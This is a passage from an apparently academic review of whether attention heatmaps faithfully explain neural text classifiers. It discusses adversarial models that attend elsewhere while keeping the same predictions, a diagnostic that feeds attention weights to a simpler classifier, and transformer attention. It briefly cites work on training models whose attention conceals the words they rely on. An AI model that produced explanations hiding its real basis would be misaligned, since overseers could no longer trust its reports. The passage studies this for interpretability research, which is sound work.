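Jain and Wiegreffe raised the possibility in 2023 that variation between seeds also counts against attention as a faithful explanation. That depends on what the heatmap is supposed to explain. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that such arguments assume two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. If that were true, different heatmaps from models that make the same predictions would prove the method unfaithful. But models that work differently can make the same predictions, and models from different seeds agree only approximately, and only on the texts tested.

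Madhyastha and Jain found that gradient scores varied between seeds in much the same way as attention, and so did scores from LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one text. Switching from attention to another importance measure would therefore not remove the variation. The shared variation is some evidence that models trained from different seeds work differently, in which case faithful explanations of them should differ too.

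The variation is much more damaging to claims about the task. A hospital that wants to learn which words in discharge summaries indicate diabetes cannot rely on one model's heatmap if another seed would have highlighted other words. Bogaert and colleagues argue that researchers should describe the whole distribution of explanations across equally accurate models. They imagine an automated court judgment with many different explanations, all equally good by the algorithm's criteria. Giving the defendant only one would be partly arbitrary, even if it sounded convincing.

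Jacovi and Goldberg suggest grading faithfulness by model, task and region of the input instead of accepting or rejecting a method outright. Diabetes suits this approach because a heatmap that highlights a few words indicating the disease deserves more trust than one for a summary with no sign of it.

Reducing the variation between seeds does not necessarily make the heatmaps more faithful. Madhyastha and Jain averaged the model's parameters over the course of training and restarted each epoch from the average, which cut the average relative entropy between seeds by about 60% on one set of models. The runs then produce more similar heatmaps, but a classifier whose hidden states all favour the same label would still give that label however its attention was distributed.

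## Training a second classifier to predict the same and attend elsewhere

Wiegreffe and Pinter had objected that no trained model computed the altered attention weights, so they tried to train one that would. Their adversary, a second BiLSTM classifier, learns to match the base model's predictions while attending to other words.

### One model for every text

The base model's predictions ŷ_b and attention weights α_b stay fixed throughout, and Wiegreffe and Pinter's published code loads them from the saved base model. The adversary has its own predictions ŷ_a and weights α_a. Training minimises the following loss, summed over the texts in each batch:

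TVD(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ KL(α_a ‖ α_b), where KL(α_a ‖ α_b) = Σ_t α_a,t ln(α_a,t / α_b,t)

The first term penalises the adversary when its predictions differ from the base model's. The KL term measures how far the adversary's attention is from the base model's, and it is subtracted, so a greater distance lowers the loss. The true labels do not appear in the loss, so the adversary learns the task only by copying the base model.

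The number λ sets the weight of the KL term relative to the TVD term. An increase of 1 in KL offsets an increase of λ in TVD. With λ = 0.001, an adversary that raises KL by 10 offsets a shift of 0.01 in its predicted probabilities. With λ = 0, the adversary is trained only to imitate the first classifier's predictions.

The adversary has to use the same parameters for every text. On IMDb, it learns from 25,000 reviews and then has to attend differently from the original classifier on unseen test reviews. But unlike Jain and Wallace's search, it can also change the hidden states, because it trains its own encoder.

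### A reward for attending to neglected words

The KL term contains the ratio of the adversary's weight to the base model's, so it becomes large when the adversary puts weight on a position to which the base model gave almost no weight. For example, a base model might give weights of 0.90 to "dullest", 0.03 to "year" and one in a million to the full stop in the invented review "The dullest film this year." The table compares three possible adversaries.

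| Adversary's attention | KL | JSD |
|---|---|---|
| All on "year" | 3.5 | 0.63 |
| All on the full stop | 13.8 | 0.69 |
| Half on "dullest", half on the full stop | 6.3 | 0.24 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter train with KL but report JSD, and the two can rank adversaries in opposite orders. The adversary that leaves half its attention on "dullest" gets almost twice the training reward of the one that shifts its attention from that word to "year", even though its JSD is much smaller.

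KL is largest when the adversary puts all its attention on the position with the smallest base weight, and KL then equals the negative logarithm of that weight. The smallest of T weights is at most 1/T, so the largest possible KL is at least ln T. This bound is about 2.9 for an average SST sentence and 7.7 for an average Anemia summary. The same λ can therefore make the KL term much larger on long texts, so λ values are not comparable across datasets. Amini and Kosseim replaced KL with JSD because JSD has an upper limit, which let them drop λ.

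The gradient of KL has another consequence. With respect to the adversary's attention score s_t, it is

∂KL/∂s_t = α_a,t (ln(α_a,t / α_b,t) − KL(α_a ‖ α_b))

If the adversary attends exactly as the base model does, the reward does not push its attention away at any position. Once the log ratio at some position is above the average, the reward raises the score there and the ratio grows further. The adversary's attention should therefore stay close to the base model's while λ is small, then move a long way at once. The SST runs look consistent with this. Raising λ from 0.00052 to 0.000525 increased the average JSD from 0.150 to 0.514.

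Chance may also have contributed to that jump, since there is only one result per setting and JSD can vary between runs with the same λ. When Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang repeated the experiment with λ = 0.000525 in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022), they got a JSD of 0.316 on SST. With the 2019 settings for the other three datasets, their JSD was higher than in 2019 on IMDb and Diabetes and lower on Anemia.

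### How far the adversaries got

For each dataset, Wiegreffe and Pinter picked the adversary with the highest F1 among those whose average JSD was above 0.4. At that level, at least 58% of the attention has moved on average.

| Dataset | Base model's F1 | Adversary's F1 | λ | TVD | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.0002 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.0005 | 0.017 | 0.481 |
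| SST | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.000525 | 0.036 | 0.514 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.0008 | 0.014 | 0.405 |

All four adversaries classify about as well as the base model. In each case, though, the selected run had the smallest λ of those that cleared the threshold, so these are the mildest adversaries that qualified. The full sweep below is more informative, and each cell gives F1, TVD and JSD.

| Dataset | λ = 0 | λ = 0.001 | λ = 0.01 |
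|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.779 / 0.012 / 0.098 | 0.690 / 0.051 / 0.646 | 0.643 / 0.069 / 0.693 |
| Anemia | 0.936 / 0.008 / 0.056 | 0.938 / 0.030 / 0.576 | 0.872 / 0.086 / 0.693 |
| SST | 0.816 / 0.032 / 0.075 | 0.815 / 0.038 / 0.623 | 0.821 / 0.036 / 0.624 |
| IMDb | 0.906 / 0.011 / 0.043 | 0.905 / 0.022 / 0.615 | 0.885 / 0.039 / 0.691 |

The IMDb run with λ = 0.001 is probably the most damaging result for heatmaps in the exchange. On average, at least 89% of the attention moved, and F1 was no lower than the base model's. A single set of trained parameters computed all the new weights, so nobody can dismiss them on the grounds that no trained model produced them.

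The same λ on Diabetes gave a similar JSD, but F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.690. If both classifiers label about as many summaries positive as are actually positive, this drop means about 54 extra errors among 1,614 summaries. With λ = 0.01, the adversaries for both hospital datasets did worse than classifiers trained with equal weights, which scored 0.706 on Diabetes and 0.899 on Anemia. On IMDb, even the most extreme adversary did slightly better than the classifier trained with equal weights.

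### Reading the curves

Wiegreffe and Pinter plotted each adversary as a point, with its average JSD on the horizontal axis and its average TVD on the vertical axis, and joined the points for each dataset. A convex curve starts almost flat and then steepens, so attention can change a lot before the predictions do. They took this shape as support for the claim that "attention is not explanation". A concave curve rises steeply at first, so even a modest change in attention makes the adversary worse at imitating the base model. They took this shape as evidence against the claim.

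The curve for IMDb is convex. Raising λ from 0 to 0.0008 increases JSD by 0.36 and TVD by only 0.003. The next step, to λ = 0.001, adds 0.21 to JSD and 0.008 to TVD. After that, JSD rises by a further 0.08 and TVD by 0.016. Most of the curves have this shape, and Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledged that it supports the claim that attention is easy to manipulate. When they plotted the classes separately, the curve was nearly concave for the positive Diabetes summaries, where they had expected adversaries to be hardest to find.

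The shape of a curve is fairly weak evidence for either conclusion. JSD has a maximum, so any curve whose TVD keeps rising as JSD nears that maximum will steepen at the end. On Anemia, for example, TVD rose from 0.074 to 0.086 while JSD could only rise from 0.690 to 0.693. Using a different measure of the distance between attention distributions could change the curve's shape for the same results. Shape also doesn't show how large the TVD is. If a concave curve never rose above a TVD of 0.02, the attention could be replaced with almost no change in the predictions.

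In the slides for their 2019 talk, Wiegreffe and Pinter treated a fast rise in the prediction-difference curves as support for attention as a faithful explanation. Jain and Wiegreffe repeated this reading in their joint 2023 talk. They then offered another interpretation of the same plot, in which even a fast rise doesn't support using attention weights as faithful explanations, because the prediction differences are small and the variation between random seeds is high.

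The differences are small on average. The highest TVD in the sweep is 0.086, on Anemia, and the highest on IMDb is 0.039. For IMDb and SST the second reading seems right, because F1 also stays close to the base model's. For Diabetes the average is misleading because only a fifth of the test summaries are positive, so an average TVD of 0.069 is compatible with a shift of up to 0.35 for the positive ones. The fall in F1 from 0.775 to 0.643 suggests that the predictions for many of them did shift.

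Later results make the Diabetes exception less certain. Using JSD in the loss, Amini and Kosseim trained Diabetes adversaries from nine random seeds. The adversaries reached an average JSD of 0.693, the maximum, and an average F1 of 0.729, compared with 0.733 for the base model. Amini and Kosseim attributed the better imitation mainly to their base model, which was weaker than the one from 2019. That can't be the full explanation, because their adversaries also had higher F1 scores than the 2019 adversaries with a similar JSD, though on a slightly different test set. Using JSD in the loss may also have helped. Once JSD reaches its maximum, an adversary can reduce the loss further only by matching the base model's predictions more closely, whereas KL has no maximum and keeps rewarding any shift of attention towards the words the base model attends to least.

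### SST as the outlier

On SST, the adversary's attention can move about as far as it will go without clear harm to its predictions. Between λ = 0 and λ = 0.01, JSD rises from 0.075 to 0.624 and TVD only from 0.032 to 0.036. Even with λ = 1, a thousand times the setting that damaged the Diabetes adversary, F1 is 0.819.

JSD on SST never gets much above 0.65, probably because the sentences are short, and this likely has little to do with resistance to manipulation. If an adversary puts all its attention on a word that the base model gave 3%, the JSD is 0.63. In a 19-word sentence, even words the base model mostly ignores may get 3%. The average of 0.624 may therefore be close to the highest possible on SST.

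Wiegreffe and Pinter noticed that the SST classifier trained with equal attention weights lies below the adversaries' curve. It matched the base model's predictions better than adversaries at a similar distance from the base model's attention, although it wasn't trained to do so. An attention layer can produce equal weights exactly by setting v to zero, which gives every position the same score. The adversary's architecture could therefore have reproduced that classifier, but adversarial training didn't produce it. The curves are upper limits on how much the predictions must change when attention changes, and a better training procedure might lower them on other datasets too.

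As with the search for each text, a success therefore proves more than a failure, because a failure may only mean that training stopped before finding a better adversary.

### Comparison with the search for each text

Wiegreffe and Pinter plotted the per-instance adversaries on the same axes. These adversaries lie well below the curves, with very different attention and almost unchanged predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the per-instance search is "a considerable exaggeration" of how easy attention is to manipulate. This is correct about whole models. On IMDb, the trained adversary had a TVD of 0.038 at a JSD of 0.69, while the per-instance search accepts only weights that keep TVD within 0.01.

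Some of that gap has nothing to do with attention. The per-instance search works inside the base model, so it starts with no difference in predictions. A trained adversary is a new network and will never match the base model's predictions perfectly. The runs with λ = 0 measure this error, since their training doesn't reward attending elsewhere. Their TVD is 0.011 on IMDb and 0.032 on SST. Subtracting these values leaves a difference of 0.011 from attending elsewhere for the IMDb adversary and about 0.006 for the SST adversary, both with λ = 0.001. The exaggeration is real on the hospital datasets but much smaller on the film reviews.

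Wiegreffe and Pinter illustrated the contrast with a phrase from an IMDb review, "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch". All three models gave the review a probability above 0.998 of being positive. The per-instance adversary put all its attention on one arbitrary word, while the trained adversary gave several words weights above 0.1. They took this as a sign that there is a limit to how far a consistent adversary can diverge from the base model. But the divergence depends on λ, and the example shows only a moderate adversary. More extreme ones in the sweep still classified well. With λ = 0.005, the average JSD on IMDb was 0.691 and the F1 was 0.888.

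### Copying the base model's mistakes

Tutek and Šnajder were at first enthusiastic about this experiment, but when they ran it on their own classifiers, they found it hard to draw conclusions from the results. One reason was that the first term of the loss requires the adversary to match the base model's predictions rather than the labels, so it has to make the same mistakes. They argued that a model which repeats another's mistakes will tend to exploit the same patterns in the texts and so attend to similar words, which severely limits the search for different attention weights.

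The runs with λ = 0 fit this argument. Nothing in their loss refers to attention, yet their average JSD from the base model was only between 0.04 and 0.10. This similarity would mean less if both models started from the same random values, and Wiegreffe and Pinter don't specify whether they did. On the other hand, the adversary may not have many of the base model's mistakes to copy. It learns from the training texts, and the base model probably makes fewer mistakes on those than on new texts because it has seen their labels.

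If imitation pulls the adversary's attention back towards the base model's, the IMDb adversary's JSD of 0.615 is more impressive, because it reached that figure in spite of the pull. The failure on the Diabetes summaries is less informative, because an adversary that was free to make different mistakes might have found another way to classify them equally well.

Tutek and Šnajder trained another base model that also had to predict masked words from their context, which encourages each hidden state to keep information about its own word. Adversaries of this model had higher TVD at the same JSD than adversaries of an ordinary classifier on every dataset, apart from one outlying point on Diabetes. The extra task also made classifiers more sensitive to altered weights in most of their tests, so the results from the trained adversary and the simpler interventions are broadly consistent about what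 makes attention hard to replace.

### Misleading, or merely different

Tutek and Šnajder's other objection applies equally to the search for each text. We can't tell from a high JSD whether the adversary's heatmap is misleading or just another reasonable explanation.

Amini and Kosseim built datasets where it is possible to check whether a heatmap misses the evidence. In the simplest, each text has between 50 and 100 tokens. One is a word with a clear positive or negative sentiment, and the rest are the word "something". The BiLSTM adversaries reached the maximum JSD of 0.693, which means that an adversary and the base model give weight to none of the same positions. The adversaries' average F1 was 0.947, against 0.974 for the base model. Only one position in each text contains any evidence, so at least one of the two heatmaps must miss it completely, even though both models classify almost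 every text correctly.

The BiLSTM makes this possible by carrying the sentiment to the hidden state at the word "something" later in the text. With an encoder that transforms each word separately, adversaries on the same texts had an average F1 of only 0.22. For recurrent classifiers, then, the second objection fairly describes what the 2019 curves leave open, but its possible defence of attention does not always hold, because misleading adversaries exist even where there is no alternative evidence.

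An adversary's heatmap may still reflect how the adversary makes its own predictions. Wen and colleagues sorted the hidden states in each text by attention weight, then estimated how much information the hidden states at each rank carried about the model's output. In ordinary BiLSTM classifiers with additive attention, ranks with more attention tended to carry more information, with an average rank correlation of 0.92. In the adversaries, the correlation was only 0.02 to 0.09 lower. This fits the idea that the encoder moves evidence into the hidden states that receive attention. The result gives heatmaps only limited support, because the measure pools many texts and concerns hidden states, while a reader looks at the words of one text.

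In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019), Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues trained accurate models that put little attention weight on words they relied on.

### From a counterexample to a measure

Jacovi and Goldberg classify the trained adversary as a proof by counterexample. Like the argument from random seeds, it relies on the doubtful assumption that models with the same predictions reason in the same way. They also expect counterexamples to exist for almost every explanation method, because an explanation approximates what the model does and therefore loses information. If so, we learn little about attention in particular from the existence of an adversary.

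The amount an adversary's predictions change when its attention moves can still be useful, because it varies between models and datasets. Amini and Kosseim turned it into a score by scaling TVD and JSD to run from 0 to 1, dividing TVD by JSD, and capping the result at 1. A score near 0 means that attention moved far while predictions hardly changed. For BiLSTM classifiers the score ranged from 0.01 on AG News to 0.12 on Anemia, and for the word-by-word encoder from 0.19 on Anemia to 0.44 on 20 Newsgroups. By this measure the encoder affects the score more than the dataset does, as one would expect if the main way to attend differently from the base model is to move information between positions.

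Like the experiment itself, these scores depend on how well training went, and they measure agreement with one base model. If that model doesn't attend to the informative words, an adversary that attends elsewhere with little change in predictions may simply be attending to those words.

### Tasks with a question

It is still unclear whether trained adversaries exist for tasks with two texts. Wen and colleagues trained them on all seven single-text datasets from Jain and Wallace's paper. On AG News, the average JSD was 0.664, with a TVD of 0.009 and no loss of accuracy. This is unsurprising, because equal weights do almost as well as learned ones on that dataset. They then tried the method on two-text tasks (three bAbI question-answering tasks and SNLI) and reported, without giving figures, that it did not seem to produce different attention distributions.

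This could mean that attention is harder to manipulate in such tasks, as the large losses from shuffling suggest. But an adversary is still possible in principle. A BiLSTM could store each place name in the hidden state of the following word, and the attention layer could then select that word instead of the name. The answers would be the same and JSD would be at its maximum.

This solution may be hard to reach through training because the encoder and the attention layer have to change together. If the attention moves to the next word before the encoder has stored the place name there, the answer is wrong and TVD rises sharply. A reward for different attention, applied from the start, could easily be too weak to push training past that point or so strong that it ruins the predictions. Starting from a BiLSTM already trained to store each name one word late would show which explanation is right.

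## Giving frozen attention weights to a classifier that reads each word alone

JSD measures how far an adversary's attention has moved, but not whether the newly highlighted words would make sense as an explanation. To address this, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave frozen attention weights to a simpler classifier and measured how well it classified texts with them. The slides for their 2019 talk list this as their third requirement for attention to be a faithful explanation, which is that the weights should work well without context.

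### A weighted bag of words

The simpler classifier is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network without recurrent connections. A single hidden layer transforms each word's embedding e_t separately, and guide weights g_t, fixed in advance for each text, average the results:

h_t = tanh(U e_t + c)

ŷ = σ(θ · Σ_t g_t h_t)

Training adjusts U, c and θ, but the guide weights g_t stay fixed during both training and testing. As with the BiLSTM, moving θ inside the sum lets us write the output as σ applied to a weighted average of word-level scores z_t, σ(Σ_t g_t z_t). But the MLP gives "good" the same score in every text, and it gets information about word order only through the guide weights.

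Suppose the MLP gives "good" a score of 3, "not" a score of −2, and "a" and "film" a score of 0. With equal weights, "not a good film" averages 0.25, which makes the probability of a positive review 0.56. With a weight of 0.7 on "not" and 0.1 on each other word, the average is −1.1 and the probability is 0.25. The MLP now classifies the phrase correctly because the negation influenced the weights it was given.

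Wiegreffe and Pinter compared four kinds of guide. The first gives every word the same weight. In the second, the MLP learns its own attention weights, so the model is the same as Jain and Wallace's averaging encoder. The third uses the base LSTM's attention weights, and the fourth uses those of an adversary trained with λ = 0.001. The table gives F1 scores.

| Guide weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
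|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the MLP | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the base LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

### The base LSTM's weights

On all four datasets, the MLP did better with the LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself, and worse with equal weights than with either. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention weights are not arbitrary, since they help a model that has no access to context. In their view, the weights encode some measure of word importance that does not depend on the model.

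This outcome was not guaranteed, because the LSTM computed its weights for hidden states, which may reveal little about the words at the same positions. Tutek and Šnajder estimated the mutual information between embeddings and hidden states, which measures how much one reveals about the other. In their ordinary BiLSTM, it was 2.3 on SST and 2.5 on IMDb for frequent words. In a version that adds each word's embedding to its hidden state, it was about 5 on both datasets, which they consider close to the highest realistic value. Weights computed for hidden states like those of the ordinary BiLSTM can evidently still pick out useful words.

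The size of the benefit is less certain, because Wiegreffe and Pinter don't report how much scores varied across training runs. On SST, the LSTM's weights beat the MLP's own by 0.007, or about 12 of 1,725 sentences, and beat equal weights by only 0.012. The accuracy of Madhyastha and Jain's BiLSTM varied by about as much between seeds. If the MLP's does too, the SST results are almost no evidence for ranking the three sets of weights.

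The other gaps between the LSTM's weights and the MLP's own correspond to about 74 of 4,356 reviews on IMDb, 34 of 1,614 summaries on Diabetes and 18 of 1,262 on Anemia, if each classifier labels about as many texts positive as there really are. Only the Anemia gap is more than twice the BiLSTM's standard deviation between seeds. The LSTM's weights do better on all four datasets, but this is only weak evidence that they are better, because it would happen about one time in 16 if the two sets of weights were equally good. The advantage of the LSTM's weights over equal weights is much clearer, at least outside SST.

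Equal weights do especially badly on Diabetes, where the MLP scored 0.404 with them and an LSTM retrained with them scored 0.706. Unlike the LSTM, the MLP cannot copy the evidence from a few decisive words to other positions.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also compared the MLP guided by the LSTM's weights with that retrained LSTM. The MLP scored higher on every dataset, which suggested to them that the attention module matters more than the word-level architecture. But this MLP indirectly benefits from the LSTM that computed its weights. Comparing an MLP that learns its own attention with an LSTM that has none separates the two components. The MLP scores higher on Anemia (0.920 to 0.899) and IMDb (0.888 to 0.879), while the LSTM scores higher on Diabetes (0.706 to 0.699) and SST (0.822 to 0.817). By this comparison, neither component is clearly more important.

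### The adversary's weights

The MLP performed poorly with the adversary's weights on three of the four datasets. On SST it scored 0.592, below the 0.667 it would get by labelling every sentence positive. On IMDb it scored 0.700, compared with 0.665 for labelling every review positive. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that adversarial weights are "usually completely incapable" of guiding a model that reads words without context.

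That claim is too strong for Diabetes, where the adversary's weights beat equal weights by 0.099. The Diabetes adversary was also a weaker classifier than the base model, so its weights may have scored low as a guide partly because it had learned the task less well. It helps to compare each guided MLP with the LSTM that supplied its weights.

| Dataset | Base LSTM | MLP with its weights | Adversary | MLP with its weights |
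|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.753 | 0.690 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.932 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.824 | 0.815 | 0.592 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The score drops by 0.187 when the Diabetes adversary's weights are passed to the MLP, but by only 0.022 when the base model's are, so the adversary's weakness as a classifier does not fully explain the MLP's lower score with its weights. The IMDb film reviews are a clearer case because the adversary classified them as well as the base model did, yet its weights were far less useful to the MLP.

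Wiegreffe and Pinter suggest that adversarial weights deprive the underlying model of some understanding of the data, but this is hard to reconcile with the IMDb adversary's own F1 of 0.905. More likely, its encoder moved the evidence into the hidden states of other words, and its attention shifted to those words. The MLP then receives a large weight on a word like "was" without the hidden state that made "was" informative. Equal weights keep every opinion word in the average, which may be why they did better than the adversary's weights on both sets of film reviews.

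All four adversaries used the same λ, although λ affects the datasets very differently. It would have been fairer to test the weights of the milder Diabetes adversary, which classified as well as the base model. Testing the whole range of λ would have shown how quickly the weights lose their usefulness as attention moves away from the base model's.

### The Anemia exception

On Anemia, the adversary's weights helped the classifier as much as the base model's did. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this to the data, since most of the summaries are positive, and positive summaries tend to contain a handful of indicative words that an adversary cannot easily replace. The Anemia adversary therefore stayed closer to the base model, with an average JSD of about 0.58, compared with more than 0.61 on the other datasets.

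This difference in JSD is small. On Anemia, at least 83% of the attention had moved, compared with at least 89% on IMDb. The up to 17% that stayed in place on Anemia could still be enough for the MLP. If 17% all fell on three decisive words in a summary of 2,188 tokens, those words would get more than 100 times the weight they get from equal weights. But on IMDb, where up to 11% may have stayed in place, the MLP did much worse than with equal weights.

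The adversary may instead have found other useful words. Wiegreffe and Pinter wrote that if adversarial weights are truly alternative, they should guide a classifier as well as the original ones do. The adversarial weights for Anemia meet this condition, and the model that computed them classifies as well as the base model. By this test, Anemia may be a case where two very different heatmaps are equally good. Reading the words each heatmap highlights in a sample of summaries would show whether the heatmaps really differ or share the few words that matter.

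### What the guide weights carry

The LSTM had learned from the labels and computed its attention weights after reading the whole text. The weights might therefore give the classifier information about the LSTM's prediction as well as the importance of each word.

Bai, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, call this a combinatorial shortcut. They built a classifier for IMDb reviews whose attention depended on the whole text but could fall only on the first five tokens and four added ones, "A", "B", "C" and "D". The added tokens appeared in every review, so they contained no information about the review itself. In one version, the classifier summed the weighted word embeddings, which stayed fixed during training, and it learned to encode the label in its choice of letter. On the training texts, averaged over ten runs, it put 68.0% of its attention on "A"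 in positive reviews. In negative reviews, it put 0.1% on "A" and about 93% on "B", "C" and "D" combined.

These weights would do very well on Wiegreffe and Pinter's diagnostic. The MLP would only need to learn a positive score for "A" and negative scores for the other letters. It could use any code based on words, including one that marks positive reviews with "the" and negative ones with "and". Because it has no information about position, it could not use a code based purely on position, such as attending to the first word in positive reviews and the last in negative ones.

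Bai and colleagues' experiment shows that training can produce such a code, but their setup made one unusually useful. The first five tokens of a review seldom reveal the verdict, so the attention layer had few better ways to improve the prediction, whereas the base LSTM could attend directly to words like "waste" or "brilliant". The IMDb adversary is also some evidence that attention weights do not widely leak a model's prediction. It read the whole review and predicted the label as well as the base model, yet its weights were much less useful to the MLP.

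Bai and colleagues propose a remedy that would suit the diagnostic. They first train the later layers with random attention weights, then fix those layers and train only the attention. One could likewise train the MLP with random or equal weights and impose the LSTM's weights only in testing. The MLP would then give "the" a score near zero, because the word is about equally common in both classes, so a code based on it would fail. Weight on "dreadful" would still help the MLP classify the text.

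Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, avoided the leak by withholding explanations at test time. A "student" model learns to predict a "teacher" model's outputs and receives the teacher's explanations only for the training texts. If the explanations help, the student should predict the teacher's outputs more accurately on new texts. Pruthi and colleagues object to an earlier method by other researchers because it supplied explanations at test time, when they can reveal the teacher's answer. The same objection applies to Wiegreffe and Pinter's diagnostic.

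The teacher was a BERT transformer fine-tuned on IMDb. Each explanation marked the 10% of tokens that a given method scored highest. One way to use the explanations was to train the student's attention to match the marked tokens. With 2,000 training texts, a BERT student agreed with the teacher on 92.6% of new reviews without explanations and 95.2% with explanations from attention. Integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, came second at 93.6%. Pruthi and colleagues also tried a deliberately leaky explanation, which marked the first 10% of tokens if the teacher's answer was positive and the next 10% if negative. This explanation lowered agreement to 88.3%.

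Attention therefore helped even when it could not leak the answer at test time. The gains were less clear for a BiLSTM student with no attention layer, which learned to predict the marked tokens as a second task. With 4,000 texts, explanations from attention raised agreement from 71.1% to 78.1%, but randomly marked tokens raised it to 75.8%. So the second task seems to have helped regardless of which tokens were marked.

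More recent work suggests that it matters when a model receives an explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compared a student that learns from explanations in training with a judge model that has them in its context when it predicts the teacher's answers. For written step-by-step reasoning, the two tests gave fairly consistent rankings of models. For explanations that list important parts of the input in a fixed template, the correlation was weaker or negative, so gains with the judge did not carry over to the student. These template explanations resemble heatmaps in content, which is a reason to be careful with a test that supplies guide weights in both training and testing.

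### Useful to another model, or used by the first

Even a guide with no leak would not show what the first model relied on. Classifier A, the invented one that reads "The dullest film this year", puts most of its attention on "dullest". Those weights would guide an MLP very well, because it can learn that "dullest" is a negative word. They would therefore pass the diagnostic, although A's prediction hardly depends on them.

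Attention weights can also fail this diagnostic even when they correctly identify the hidden states the model uses. On Amini and Kosseim's artificial texts, a BiLSTM adversary can attend only to copies of the word "something" and still predict the sentiment from their hidden states. An MLP with those weights would average copies of a single word-level score and return the same output for every text. The diagnostic therefore tests whether the highlighted words are informative by themselves, which matters to someone reading a heatmap, but not whether the attention weights reflect how the model uses its hidden states.

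The two questions can have different answers in practice, because attention still tracked informative hidden states in Wen and colleagues' adversaries, which were trained with smaller values of λ. Wen and colleagues also froze the attention weights of a BiLSTM and trained the encoder and output layer around them, to test whether the encoder would move information to the heavily weighted positions. The correlation between attention and information fell by 0.71 on SST and 0.16 on IMDb, which suggests that the encoder did not reliably move information there. However, they describe the frozen values as a constant. If every position had the same weight, ranking positions by weight would be arbitrary, and the experiment would be weak evidence about whether the encoder moves information.

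Pruthi and colleagues' results also show that a method can do well on a test of reliance and badly on a test of usefulness. Deleting the words that LIME marked changed the teacher's output more than deleting those marked by any other method, by 0.32 on average compared with 0.28 for attention. By this measure, LIME was best at finding words the teacher relied on. Yet with 2,000 texts, LIME's explanations left the BERT student's agreement at 92.6%, the same as with no explanations. Pruthi and colleagues warn that deletion produces unnatural texts, and that LIME has an advantage because it learns from similar ones.

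Later writers have treated the diagnostic differently. Bibal and colleagues leave it out of their summary of Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply. Galassi, Lippi and Torroni (2019), in *Attention in Natural Language Processing*, propose a similar test, using attention weights as inputs to a different model to see whether they select relevant information. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes the result as showing that attention provides meaningful explanations that do not depend on the model. But a faithful explanation must depend on the model, because it describes how that model reached its prediction. Wen and colleagues write, more carefully, that the result weakens the claim that attention is not explanation without suggesting that attention is explanation.

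This seems right. The diagnostic is good evidence that trained attention does not fall on arbitrary words, and it distinguishes "waste" from "was", which the base model's own output does not. But finding out whether a prediction depended on "waste" would still require intervening in the model that made it, as Serrano and Smith did when they removed attention weights.

Explanations that are useful to a model may not be useful to people. Pruthi and colleagues asked 30 crowdworkers to study 40 reviews with the teacher's predictions and explanations, then guess its predictions for 20 more reviews shown without explanations. The workers were right 69.0% of the time after studying explanations from attention, 68.0% after LIME and 75.0% after randomly marked words. None of these differences was statistically significant, but with about ten people per group, only a very large difference would have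 been.

The guide weights do help to explain one model directly, the guided MLP itself. Each word contributes exactly g_t z_t to its output, and z_t depends on that word alone. Its F1 is within 0.022 of the base LSTM's on Diabetes and within 0.007 on the other three datasets. Someone who needs an explanation could therefore use the MLP as the classifier and the LSTM only to supply the attention weights. How the LSTM chose those weights would remain unexplained, and they could still carry a hidden code, but a reader could check the word-level scores for such a code. Jain and Wiegreffe later built a system together that follows a similar plan.

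## Altering attention weights in transformers

The 2019 classifiers had one attention layer, which computed one set of weights per text. Transformers stack many attention layers, and each layer runs several attention mechanisms, called heads, in parallel. Researchers still flatten, shift and remove attention weights in these models, but the results are harder to interpret.

### From one set of weights to many

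A transformer keeps one vector x_i for every position i and updates it layer by layer. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, write the attention step as

o_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j

x_i(new) = x_i + o_i

Here A_ij is the attention weight from position i to position j, and v_j is the "value" vector computed from x_j. The equations leave out the MLP that normally follows attention in each layer.

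The second line includes a residual path, which carries x_i past attention to the next layer whatever the weights are. Attention only adds to x_i, whereas in the BiLSTM classifier the weighted average was the only route from the text to the output.

The first line looks like the weighted average in the classifier, and the same arithmetic holds for a single layer. If new weights A′ replace A, the head's output at position i changes by exactly Σ_j (A′_ij − A_ij) v_j. But every later layer then computes its values and attention weights from the altered vectors. Jain and Wallace could change the weights without changing any hidden state, which is possible in a transformer only in the last layer or if the experimenter freezes everything downstream.

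A transformer also has no single heatmap to test. Jain and Wiegreffe gave the example of a LLaMA language model with 13 billion parameters, which has 40 layers with 40 heads each. Every head computes a set of weights for every position, so a text of 100 tokens produces 40 × 40 × 100 = 160,000 attention patterns. For BERT, they described a simplification that takes only the last layer's attention from the special token used for classification and combines the heads. This yields one heatmap but leaves out the earlier layers. The problem with the hidden state at "was" also recurs at every layer, so by the last layer a position's vector may have little to do with the word that was originally there. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) cites work in which residual connections, MLPs and the mixing of heads rapidly dissolve the identity of individual tokens.

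### Equal weights in every head

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) imposed equal attention weights on small transformers after training. Tutek and Šnajder ran a similar test on a trained BiLSTM, giving it equal weights only at test time.

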